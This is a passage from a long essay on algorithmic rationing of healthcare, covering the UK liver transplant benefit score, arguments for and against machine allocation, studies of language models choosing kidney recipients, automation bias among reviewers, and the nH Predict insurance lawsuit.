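In the Edinburgh results, some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The joint response quotes this finding in its request for a review of the weight given to age. The comparison measured scores rather than transplants. However, after the scheme began, livers did move from younger to older recipients, and death rates became more equal across ages. The corresponding American and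 European schemes did not favour patients by age.

The formula had already been criticised on other grounds. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison argued for greater transparency. They followed it with an authors' reply in the same journal that July. The joint response cites their letters when it discusses an unintended consequence for patients with liver cancer, which NHS Blood and Transplant had tried to correct by adjusting the formula.

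PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement of September 2025, describes a problem wider than the number of deaths. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties, and reports that these patients often wait longer than others. A patient who received a liver at 39, after more than three years on the list, wrote in the joint response: "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score values such a year the same as a year in good health. It therefore counts much of this patient's wait as survival without a transplant, which makes the transplant look less beneficial.

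### Whether fewer people died

The best evidence for the scheme comes from Allen and colleagues, who compared national records from before and after the change and found significantly lower mortality on the waiting list (p < 0.0001). Survival measured from the day patients joined the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse. In the first two years, 68% of livers from donors who died of a brain injury were offered through the score to the adults and larger children it was designed for.

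Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the formula, because the scheme introduced the score and the national list on the same day. Ending the zones might have saved lives under any sensible ranking, including one based on need. Some of the people who did the analysis had also designed and monitored the scheme, although they used the national transplant registry rather than their own records.

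Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period up to September 2025, reports the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This proportion was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. The range is hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted some of these years, but the figures do not show that the scheme has consistently reduced deaths.

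Even a lasting fall in deaths would not settle the dispute over age. In a count of deaths, a death at 27 counts the same as one at 67, and the count leaves out a patient who survives three years of severe illness before getting a liver. People who object to the ranking for these reasons reject the measure itself, so better results on it will not persuade them.

### How long a correction takes

Several groups share control of the formula. The Liver Advisory Group, a committee of NHS Blood and Transplant, writes the allocation policy, a smaller core group reviews it, and a separate governance body must approve it. According to the British Liver Trust, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers make the final decision on major changes, such as those arising from a review.

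Routine corrections have been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 committee paper, records that the models dated from 2014 and that the advisory group had agreed to update their estimates regularly. It also notes concern about the number of offers going to patients with liver cancer. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the scheme launched.

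NHS Blood and Transplant made a further correction on 23 May 2023, less than eight months after the update. Statisticians had found that being in hospital was a significant predictor for patients without cancer, and the updated formula included it. After discussions in the monitoring committee and the core group, the organisation set the factor's weight to zero despite the statistical finding.

The organisation has acted even faster when something was plainly wrong. On 11 September 2019, during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, an untested change got into the liver program and altered how many patients appeared on the list for named offers. Staff removed it eight days later. The episode also shows that a ranking can change without anyone deciding to change it.

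During the pandemic, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could give an offered liver to any patient in urgent need instead of a patient the formula had named. Surgeons carried out 140 planned adult liver transplants in that period, some with livers from donors outside the national scheme. Doctors could evidently still choose recipients themselves two years after the formula came into use. This counts against the claim that delegating such decisions quickly becomes irreversible, although these doctors had kept in practice by choosing recipients for livers the scheme did not cover.

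Changing the objective has taken longer than suspending the ranking. In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant formally reviewed the whole scheme and consulted patients, the public and clinicians. According to PSC Support's response to the draft, the reviewers' proposals included a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They also wanted age to stop counting as an unadjusted variable, and a more flexible system that could incorporate new evidence quickly. Moving from benefit to need would change the scheme's objective, whereas earlier updates had changed only the estimates used to pursue it.

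The charity supported most of this but was alarmed that some adjustments had still not been implemented more than five years after the responsible groups agreed to them. It asked for adequate resources and for computer systems that could accommodate changes. People still had the authority to change the formula, and it was simple enough for statisticians to understand, but this kind of control does not help patients who die before an agreed change is implemented.

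The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients on the main list by the Transplant Benefit Score. In November, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, statisticians were working out what effect the review's recommendations would have. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the co-author of the critical letter to *The Lancet*, which would mean that the organisation chose one of the formula's critics to help lead its replacement.

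### Declining, appealing and rewriting

Doctors and officials can intervene at three points, but only rewriting the formula changes how it scores patients. The most common intervention is a surgeon declining an offer. The surgeon decides whether the liver suits the patient, considering risks that the score may miss. The offer is valid only for the named patient, so a centre that declines cannot keep the liver for another of its patients. The next patient in the existing ranking gets the offer, and the patient whose surgeon declined stays on the list.

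Surgeons often decline the livers they are offered. In the scheme's first ninety months, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, the program assigned 4,419 livers to the main list, and only 2,389 of them (54%) were transplanted through a named offer. One patient on the scheme received 34 offers. Districts in Sierra Leone reported carrying out every proposed delivery, and the contrast suggests that the surgeons' review is more than a formality. But surgeons examine only the match between a liver and a patient, and nobody at that stage asks whether the patient should have been at the top of the list.

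Since 2011, doctors have been able to appeal to a national panel to admit a patient who falls outside the usual criteria. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the request, and four votes are enough for approval. The panel approved 128 of 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020. A successful appeal puts the patient on a list but doesn't raise their score. In practice, though, a successful appeal for super-urgent status puts the patient ahead of everyone the formula ranks.

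Rewriting the scoring formula can mean updating its estimates or changing its objective. Either can change every patient's position on the main list at once, including patients whose doctors have never questioned a score. An individual patient or surgeon cannot rewrite the formula alone, because doing so requires committees, statisticians and programmers.

Doctors can still bypass the ranking when a liver goes to a centre rather than to a named patient, because they choose who receives it. PSC Support says this has been a lifeline for some of the people it represents. The charity wants the arrangement to continue until a revised scheme has proved fair.

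The reviewers also proposed a tool for calculating scores and an appeal that would let patients already on the list challenge their priority. PSC Support regards the tool as essential to the appeal, because patients need to see and understand a score before they can contest it.

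## Why machine allocation is defended as the logical choice

The liver formula and Sierra Leone's software each replaced a method with obvious faults. Defenders of such systems can go further and call machine allocation the logical choice. They combine several arguments that rest on different assumptions, so one can fail without undermining the others.

### The arguments and their assumptions

The simplest argument is that software gets more benefit from the same stock. Sierra Leone's trial offers some support, and *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) describes a task that people could hardly do as well as software. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is a poor match can swap donors with another patient in the same position. Finding the set of swaps that produces the most transplants is computationally hard, because the number of possible sets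 grows exponentially. The argument assumes that the measure of benefit captures what matters and that software is compared with the best practical alternative, which in Sierra Leone is a simple head count rather than the old spreadsheet.

Another argument is that software treats like cases alike. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, imagines an emergency department with one CT scanner and two patients, one with a suspected stroke and one with suspected bleeding in the brain after a car crash. The rule is to scan the more urgent case first, but it doesn't specify which case that is, and the answer may depend on which doctor is on duty. A program would estimate both patients' risks in the same way every time. This helps only if the program's data include every difference that matters morally. For example, if a broken bridge has cut off a clinic but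 the program has no record of it, the program will treat that clinic like any other. And if the program's estimate is wrong, it will repeat the error at every hospital that uses it.

Software may also reduce favouritism. Segal notes that two doctors competing for one resource can each exaggerate how ill their own patient is, and Conitzer adds that nobody can bribe an AI system. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) cites a history of a Seattle committee that decided who would receive dialysis in the 1960s. According to that history, the committee relied heavily on judgements of social worth that favoured the better-off. But a program can also be unfair if its inputs are false or biased. The same paper mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles gave false answers to get a better score. A program that learns from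 past decisions can also reproduce the prejudices in them.

The argument from inspectable rules is that machine allocation can be less secretive than allocation by doctors. Segal observes that most patients never find out when doctors have rationed their care. Writing a program forces an institution to state its rules, which the public can then debate and patients can appeal against. Conitzer points out that auditors can test even an opaque system by feeding it many invented cases. These checks work only if the institution publishes the rules or admits the auditors, and also follows what the system proposes. Conitzer acknowledges that much of the transparency disappears if officials can overrule the system whenever they like, but that a promise never to overrule it makes its mistakes more dangerous. He suggests allowing an override only when a supermajority of human judges agrees. An institution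 has a reason to restrict overrides even when they do no harm on average, because each one could allow favouritism. Step 2 of the five-step argument could therefore come about as a deliberate safeguard against corruption.

The most forceful argument is that refusing machine allocation does harm. If a program would let a ministry treat 500 more patients a year, an official who rejects it has some responsibility for the 500 who go without. This argument depends on every assumption above, and it also assumes that the ministry must choose between the program and its planners. Suppose that employing two planners and keeping their skills current costs as much as treating 20 patients. The ministry could adopt the program, keep the planners and still treat 480 more people than before. The 500 patients are a strong reason to adopt the program, but only 20 of them would go untreated if the ministry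 kept its planners.

### The best means and the right objective

Calling an allocation "logical" can mean that it best achieves a given objective or that the objective itself is right. Computers can sometimes prove that an allocation best achieves an objective, but this does not show that the objective is right. For example, helping the worst off can conflict with helping those who would benefit most, and proving which allocation best serves each aim does not settle which aim to choose.

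Suppose a health service has 100 courses of a drug and two groups of 100 patients. Patients in group A can expect one healthy year without the drug and three with it. Patients in group B can expect five without it and eight with it.

| Rule | Recipients | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off first | Group A | 200 |
| Help those who benefit most | Group B | 300 |

A program can find the best allocation under either rule. Given an objective f, it can return an allocation x* and prove that f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every allocation x that the stock allows. The proof takes f as given. Every possible allocation is the best one for some objective, such as one that scores that allocation 1 and all others 0. To conclude that group B should get the drug, the health service must also assume that total years gained are what matters, which the calculation doesn't establish.

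The proof does give a good reason to avoid waste. If one clinic's tablets expire while another clinic turns patients away, moving the tablets is better by nearly any objective people hold. Some of the improvement in Sierra Leone probably came from reducing this kind of waste. People start to disagree about objectives when one group can gain only at another's expense.

Segal accepts this limit and takes no position on which principle of rationing is just. Segal argues only that, once the technology has matured, algorithms could apply a chosen principle more faithfully than doctors do.

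Das draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's work on *local justice*, the study of how particular institutions share out scarce goods and burdens, to explain how institutions have chosen their principles in practice. Most American homelessness services put the greatest need first. Some selective schools admit the children who will do best afterwards, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics treat the wounded whom treatment will help most, passing over those who will recover anyway and those they can't save. Das argues that none of these principles is best everywhere. He also suggests that organ waiting lists often favour the sickest, even though another order might give better results overall, because people don't want to live in a society that might abandon them.

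Software can calculate the *price of fairness*, which is the benefit lost by following a fairness rule, usually expressed as a share of the largest possible benefit. In the example it is (300 − 200) / 300, or one third. Das reports that in his research with Nguyen and Garnett, putting the greatest gain first often had a lower price of fairness than putting the most vulnerable first, which may partly explain why societies accept battlefield-style triage in emergencies. A committee that knows this figure can make a better-informed decision, but it still has to decide whether following the rule justifies the lost benefit.

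A critic of Das could answer that long use does not make a principle just, and that the Seattle committee was a local institution too. Das warns that a series of locally just decisions can leave one group losing everywhere, and a common measure such as years of healthy life might reveal that pattern. This is a good reason not to defer to tradition, although someone would still have to choose the measure.

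*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) goes further and argues that some of these questions have no single right answer. The argument comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The health service's committee, for example, might be unable to say whether helping group A or group B is better. If the two plans were exactly equal, one extra year for group B would settle the matter. But most members would probably still hesitate if plan B added 301 years instead of 300, so the plans are not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". On this view, a more powerful computer would not help, and people have to commit to one value or the other.

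The committee might instead be hesitating because a correct exchange rate exists and its members don't know it. Even if Chang is right, a society could make its commitment once, in public, and then let software apply it to thousands of cases. Kozlovski's argument is therefore a reason not to let software choose the objective, but it says little about whether software should plan the deliveries.

### Whether people can keep the moral part

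Conitzer doubts that setting goals can always be separated so clearly from carrying them out. He gives seven reasons for automating decisions with a moral component: speed, scale, complex optimisation, better predictions of consequences, transparency, human weakness under conditions such as fatigue, and lower cost. He does not claim that they outweigh the risks. Each reason affects how much human review is possible. There is no time for a person to review the decision of a self-driving car about to crash, but there is time at a medicines agency that delivers once a quarter. Where the reason is scale, Conitzer recommends that people review a sample of decisions, and a larger sample when each decision matters more.

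Moral decisions are hardest to reserve for humans when allocation requires complex optimisation. A kidney exchange, for example, might consider patients' ages and health as well as the number of transplants. As a compromise, a program could produce a shortlist for a committee to choose from, but there are too many possible sets of swaps to list, so the program needs some way to decide which are good enough to show. If its method ignores something the committee cares about, the committee may never see the best option.

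People can reduce this problem by setting the weights beforehand. Conitzer and colleagues have proposed a method for learning such weights from people's judgements. The exchange could then run the program under several sets of weights and show the committee which patients would miss out under each. Members would still see only the results of those weights, and weights that seem fair in the abstract can have results that nobody foresaw. So people can keep control of the objective without examining every option, provided they regularly check its results.

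### Language models given a kidney to allocate

The formula for allocating donor livers has a written objective that anyone can dispute. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, will also rank patients if asked, but its priorities come from its training and nobody has listed them.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the same choices that earlier researchers had given to people. Each scenario had one kidney and two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model answered all 14 scenarios 60 times. The models usually agreed with most people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but less reliably when they differed only in number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favoured patients with fewer dependents.

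The differences were larger when considerations conflicted. In a separate test with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger heavy drinker in poor health. In scenarios designed to divide opinion, most models often disagreed with the majority of people about which patient to choose. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, and less to time spent waiting.

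The models also showed much less disagreement. People went against the majority in about 17% of their choices, while the models' responses did so in between 0.2% and 6%. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, the models seldom chose it. Rewording that option in several ways, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", changed how often some models chose it, but all of them still did so rarely.

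Training on 3,960 human choices made four smaller models' choices more like people's. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree built from the same data. Training also made the models express indecision, but over 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice.

Three of the same researchers obtained a very different result a year later. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on allocating a kidney between two patients. One had no history of harming their health, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost exactly as people did, at 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42. Most people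 gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, whereas the models' usual answer was to choose at random. Extended reasoning, if anything, made that answer more common.

Wording mattered here too, as the models were much less willing to blame the patient when asked whether the patient was at "fault" for missing out, rather than "responsible". People showed no comparable change. The main results held when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, and the models behaved similarly in scenarios about lung cancer and hip replacements.

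The models in the earlier experiment hardly ever flipped a coin, while those in the later one usually chose a lottery. Both the models and the questions were partly different. The earlier scenarios listed drinking as one fact among several, but the later ones described one patient as losing out because of a "negative attribute" and asked about responsibility and fairness. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. In either case, a hospital that adopts a new model version or rewrites a prompt might change who gets a kidney without anyone having decided to change the policy, which would be a form of step 4.

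A model that disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong, since a popular preference can be unjust, and many people would defend refusing to ration care by blame. But a hospital that used such a model would adopt priorities it had neither chosen nor published, which undermines the argument that machine allocation follows rules people can inspect. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), a study of hypothetical organ allocation, states that it does not endorse using language models for real medical decisions.

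### What the public prefers

Public support would not make an allocation just, but it affects what governments can do. The most relevant evidence is *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), for which Rolison, Gooding and colleagues at the University of Essex questioned UK residents recruited online. Participants preferred staff by default, although the paper's subtitle presents autonomous technology as "a compelling alternative to humans". In a sample of 771 people, the average rating for letting staff decide on waiting lists was 3.95 out of 5, against 2.93 for an autonomous computer program.

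The preference changed when participants learned how well staff and programs performed. In one study, 300 people judged imaginary centres that decided who would see a specialist first for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. An independent panel had supposedly given each centre one to five stars for flexible thinking and communication, emotional sensitivity, freedom from bias and freedom from error. Participants gave staff with three stars in every category an average of 2.90 for appropriateness, and a program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for the rest 3.00. A program with five stars for emotional sensitivity still scored lower than the three-star staff.

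Another 153 people compared programs with staff directly, on a scale from −3 (staff most appropriate) to +3 (program much more appropriate). When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24, a slight preference for staff. The next table shows the averages when the program outperformed staff on one quality and matched them on the others.

| Program's performance | Flexible thinking and communication | Freedom from bias | Freedom from error |
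|---|---|---|---|
| Better than staff | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Much better than staff | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

These are modest preferences on a scale that runs to 3. They also depend on an independent panel having found that the program was better, and real patients seldom know this. Participants tended to think programs were less biased than staff, but Rolison and colleagues caution that people may not realise how a program can pick up bias from its data.

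In the last study, 310 people read either that the centres had to follow fixed rules or that they had to write their own. This did not significantly affect whether people chose staff or programs. The result gives no sign that the public would resist more strongly if software began to choose the objective. But it does not show that people are happy for software to set the rules, because they were asked only whether staff or programs were more suitable.

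Other studies have found firmer opposition. As Rolison and colleagues summarise them, Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions about medicine, parole and military drones, partly because machines seem to lack thought and feeling. Longoni and colleagues found that people preferred a doctor's assessment even when told that a program performed better. The Essex participants were judging waiting lists for strangers, whereas many of Longoni's were considering their own health, and her team found less resistance when the patient was an average person. Someone might well accept a program that manages other people's physiotherapy queue but object when it refuses their own transplant. Longoni's participants were also told about overall performance, while the Essex participants could see which quality the program was better at.

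### The dignity objection

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that such a patient would have a legitimate complaint even if the refusal were correct. She holds that people owe one another *recognition respect*, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person who understands what the decision means for that particular life, endorses it as their own and communicates it. A doctor who merely reports a program's output does not do this. The program cannot do it either, because in her view AI lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Showing that the program always agrees with human experts would therefore not answer her objection.

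She also argues that delegation harms the people who delegate. Judges who must apply a law to the person in front of them keep asking whether the law is right, and citizens who take part in hard decisions keep a sense of responsibility for their society. If they hand these decisions over, those capacities weaken. This resembles step 3, except that the lost skill is moral judgement rather than planning.

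The strongest reply is that the patients who would go without under a worse method have dignity too. A sympathetic doctor is little comfort to someone who dies because a less accurate process gave the liver to another patient. Human rationing also often fails Susienka's test, since patients who never learn that a doctor has rationed their care receive no recognition. A person could also bear the weight of the decision at a different stage. The officials who adopt a formula could answer for it publicly, and a doctor who understands and accepts it could explain the result to the patient.

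Susienka partly accepts this, allowing that AI may sometimes be the best option overall and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer it. She wants a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. Her objection is best understood as a drawback that a program's greater accuracy has to outweigh, and its strength varies with the decision. It is strongest when a doctor's own patient is refused a treatment, because the doctor has a particular duty to that person. It is much weaker for the manager of a medical store, who has never met the patients and works only with expected numbers.

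Susienka doubts that keeping a human reviewer would meet the objection at little cost, because reviewers face psychological and institutional pressure to go along with the system, and the time they spend disagreeing with it reduces the savings that justified buying it. When a doctor signs a ranking she has no real chance of changing, the patient does not get a human decision. Susienka also cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

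## How a recommendation becomes the decision

A doctor may sign a program's ranking because she has come to trust it, or because she disagrees with it but expects trouble if she objects. Her signature looks the same either way. Reviewers' trust depends on what they notice, and their willingness to object depends on what their employer rewards and punishes.

### Why reviewers go along

Even a diligent reviewer can develop automation bias. If a program is right in 97 cases out of 100, a reviewer who checks every case thoroughly spends nearly all her effort confirming correct answers, and after a few weeks a glance may seem sufficient. Glancing is a reasonable response to the program's record, but it fails in the three cases where the program is wrong and her review is needed.

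Workload can have the same effect on a reviewer who stays alert. If she has 60 cases in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to read each patient's notes, she can read the notes for 24 cases and must sign the other 36 unread. A lawsuit alleges an extreme version of this, in which doctors at the insurer Cigna denied claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American health insurers. Cigna is contesting the case.

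A reviewer who is unsure about a recommendation may follow it for fear of blame, because she can blame the program if the recommendation turns out to be bad but has no such excuse if she overrides a good one. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Reviewers who fear being blamed for overriding a recommendation may therefore be right.

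A reviewer can have plenty of time, spot the program's mistake and trust her own judgment, yet still approve its figure because management has tied her bonus or job to staying close to it.

### Experiments on people checking a program

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

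| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestions were right, but it more than doubled the chance of a correct grade when they were wrong. A hospital that replaced its senior radiologists with cheaper juniors might therefore see no change in quality until the software made mistakes. This makes the loss of skills, step 3 of the five-step argument, harder to detect. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

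Teaching people about AI does not seem to keep them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's advice, alongside their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the advice was sound in all six cases, while for the others it contained deliberate errors in three. The doctors with sound advice scored 85% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73%. The trial was small, and it does not show how either group would have done without advice.

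Reviewers did much better in a real public service. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave them wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their review prevented some of the mistakes a fully automatic system would have made.

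Independent information is a plausible reason the hotline staff did better than the radiologists. The hotline staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include, so they had grounds for doubting a score that did not fit the allegation. The radiologists had the same image that the supposed AI system had graded. This was not a randomised comparison, however, and the two jobs differ in many other ways.

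### What nH Predict estimates and who signs

A lawsuit in Minnesota over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital, concerns the managerial route. The software's owner, naviHealth, manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans' public health insurance. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. The insurer rations the number of days of care it will pay for, although these days, unlike donor livers, don't come from a fixed stock.

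According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the software compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. The news site STAT, which investigated the tool in 2023, reported that it compares patients by diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's outputs, which include the expected length of stay in a skilled nursing facility (a home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation), likely improvement in the patient's abilities, amount of therapy, risk of a return to hospital, help needed at home and the places where similar patients went next.

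Such a forecast describes what happened to similar people, which may differ from what this patient needs. If insurers ended some of those earlier stays too soon, the database will include those stays and the forecast will reproduce the error. The forecast may also miss something decisive, such as a flight of stairs at home or a husband who can no longer lift his wife.

People make the formal decisions. According to the company's memorandum, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them review the cases of patients already in a facility. A coordinator can approve further care, but if she cannot establish that it is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these directors, all physicians, can sign a denial. The company says they apply Medicare's criteria to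 each patient without relying on nH Predict.

In principle, this arrangement protects patients, because a coordinator who thinks the forecast is too short can approve more days herself, while only a doctor can refuse them. But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, although they decide the final schedule using their clinical judgement. This gives the forecast some influence even if no medical director sees it. Suppose that two patients need the same care, but the software predicts 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator schedules each review for the predicted date, the first patient could be refused further care a week earlier than the second.

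### Allegations and the company's reply

In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients and families suing the company contend that the software's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

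If such a target existed, its strictness would depend on whether managers applied it to each patient or to a coordinator's total. For one patient with a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, which leaves no room for judgement. For a coordinator with 50 such patients, 1% of the total 850 days is eight and a half days. She could let one patient stay a week longer, but doing the same for a second would put her over the limit unless another patient left early. Either way, she would have a reason to refer a doubtful case to a medical director instead of approving it, whatever she thought of the forecast.

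UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about how the company uses the software and disciplines staff. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company says that only medical directors make its coverage decisions, and that the tool suggests care and helps families plan the next step.

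Even if a physician signed every denial, as the company says, targets lower in the organization could have determined which cases reached physicians and when. The directors could still correct this by approving the extra days themselves. The number of cases each director handled, the time spent on them and the share of referrals that ended in approval would help to show whether they did.

### The case so far

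Gene Lokken, for whom the case is named, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The plaintiffs say the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The lawsuit began in November 2023.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. The insurer's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the question became whether it had kept that promise. The accuracy of nH Predict does not settle this question, because the promise was about who would make the decisions.

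On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents on how the software works, what its makers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The order also covers the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, the work of its internal AI Review Board, and evaluations, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors. The company must also identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. These records bear on the managerial route because they could show what happened to employees who departed from the forecast.

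Elkins refused requests for the software's source code, rules and data, and for the medical guidelines behind it. She also did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that question for a later stage. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the documents will not be public, so outsiders may have to wait for a trial or a published ruling.

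The case has moved slowly since then. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company obtained an extension to 29 April to produce the documents. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins let the company amend its defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). In its answer three days later, the company pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients.

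### What successful appeals can and cannot measure

Social media posts have claimed that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 18 reversals are very weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that patients did not appeal.

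People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. If they have the strongest cases, or relatives with the time and confidence to fight, the reversal rate would exaggerate how often denials are wrong. It could also understate this if the patients with the greatest need are too ill or confused to appeal.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has better figures. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined June 2024 requests to 19 insurance organisations for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 180 appeals, 171 reversals and 820 denials that nobody challenged. The next table uses three guesses about the unchallenged denials, on the assumption that every reversed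 denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| Assumed share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 100% |
| Half | 581 | 29% |
| 95% | 950 | 18% |

The same reversal rate is therefore possible whether 17% or 95% of denials are wrong. An insurer could narrow this range by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials that patients accepted.

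A denial may be reversed even if the first reviewer made no mistake on the information available. Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023), a news report on an earlier analysis, mentions that the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. An insurer might also give way because contesting an appeal costs more than paying for the care.

The figures are an even worse measure of nH Predict's accuracy. Finding its error rate would require comparing the stays it predicted with the stays patients needed, including cases where it predicted too long a stay, which nobody appeals. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials naviHealth had issued, but these concerned admission requests in June 2024. UnitedHealth Group says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If that is correct,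 the 97% applies to denials made without the tool, through human review or some other process.

Denial rates are also hard to interpret, because UnitedHealth brought in the contractor naviHealth and its software together, much as the British liver scheme introduced its score and its national list on the same day. The plaintiffs cite a 2024 Senate report which found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, after it began using naviHealth. A contractor can evidently deny a great deal of care without nH Predict. Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, two settings where the company says it does not use the program.

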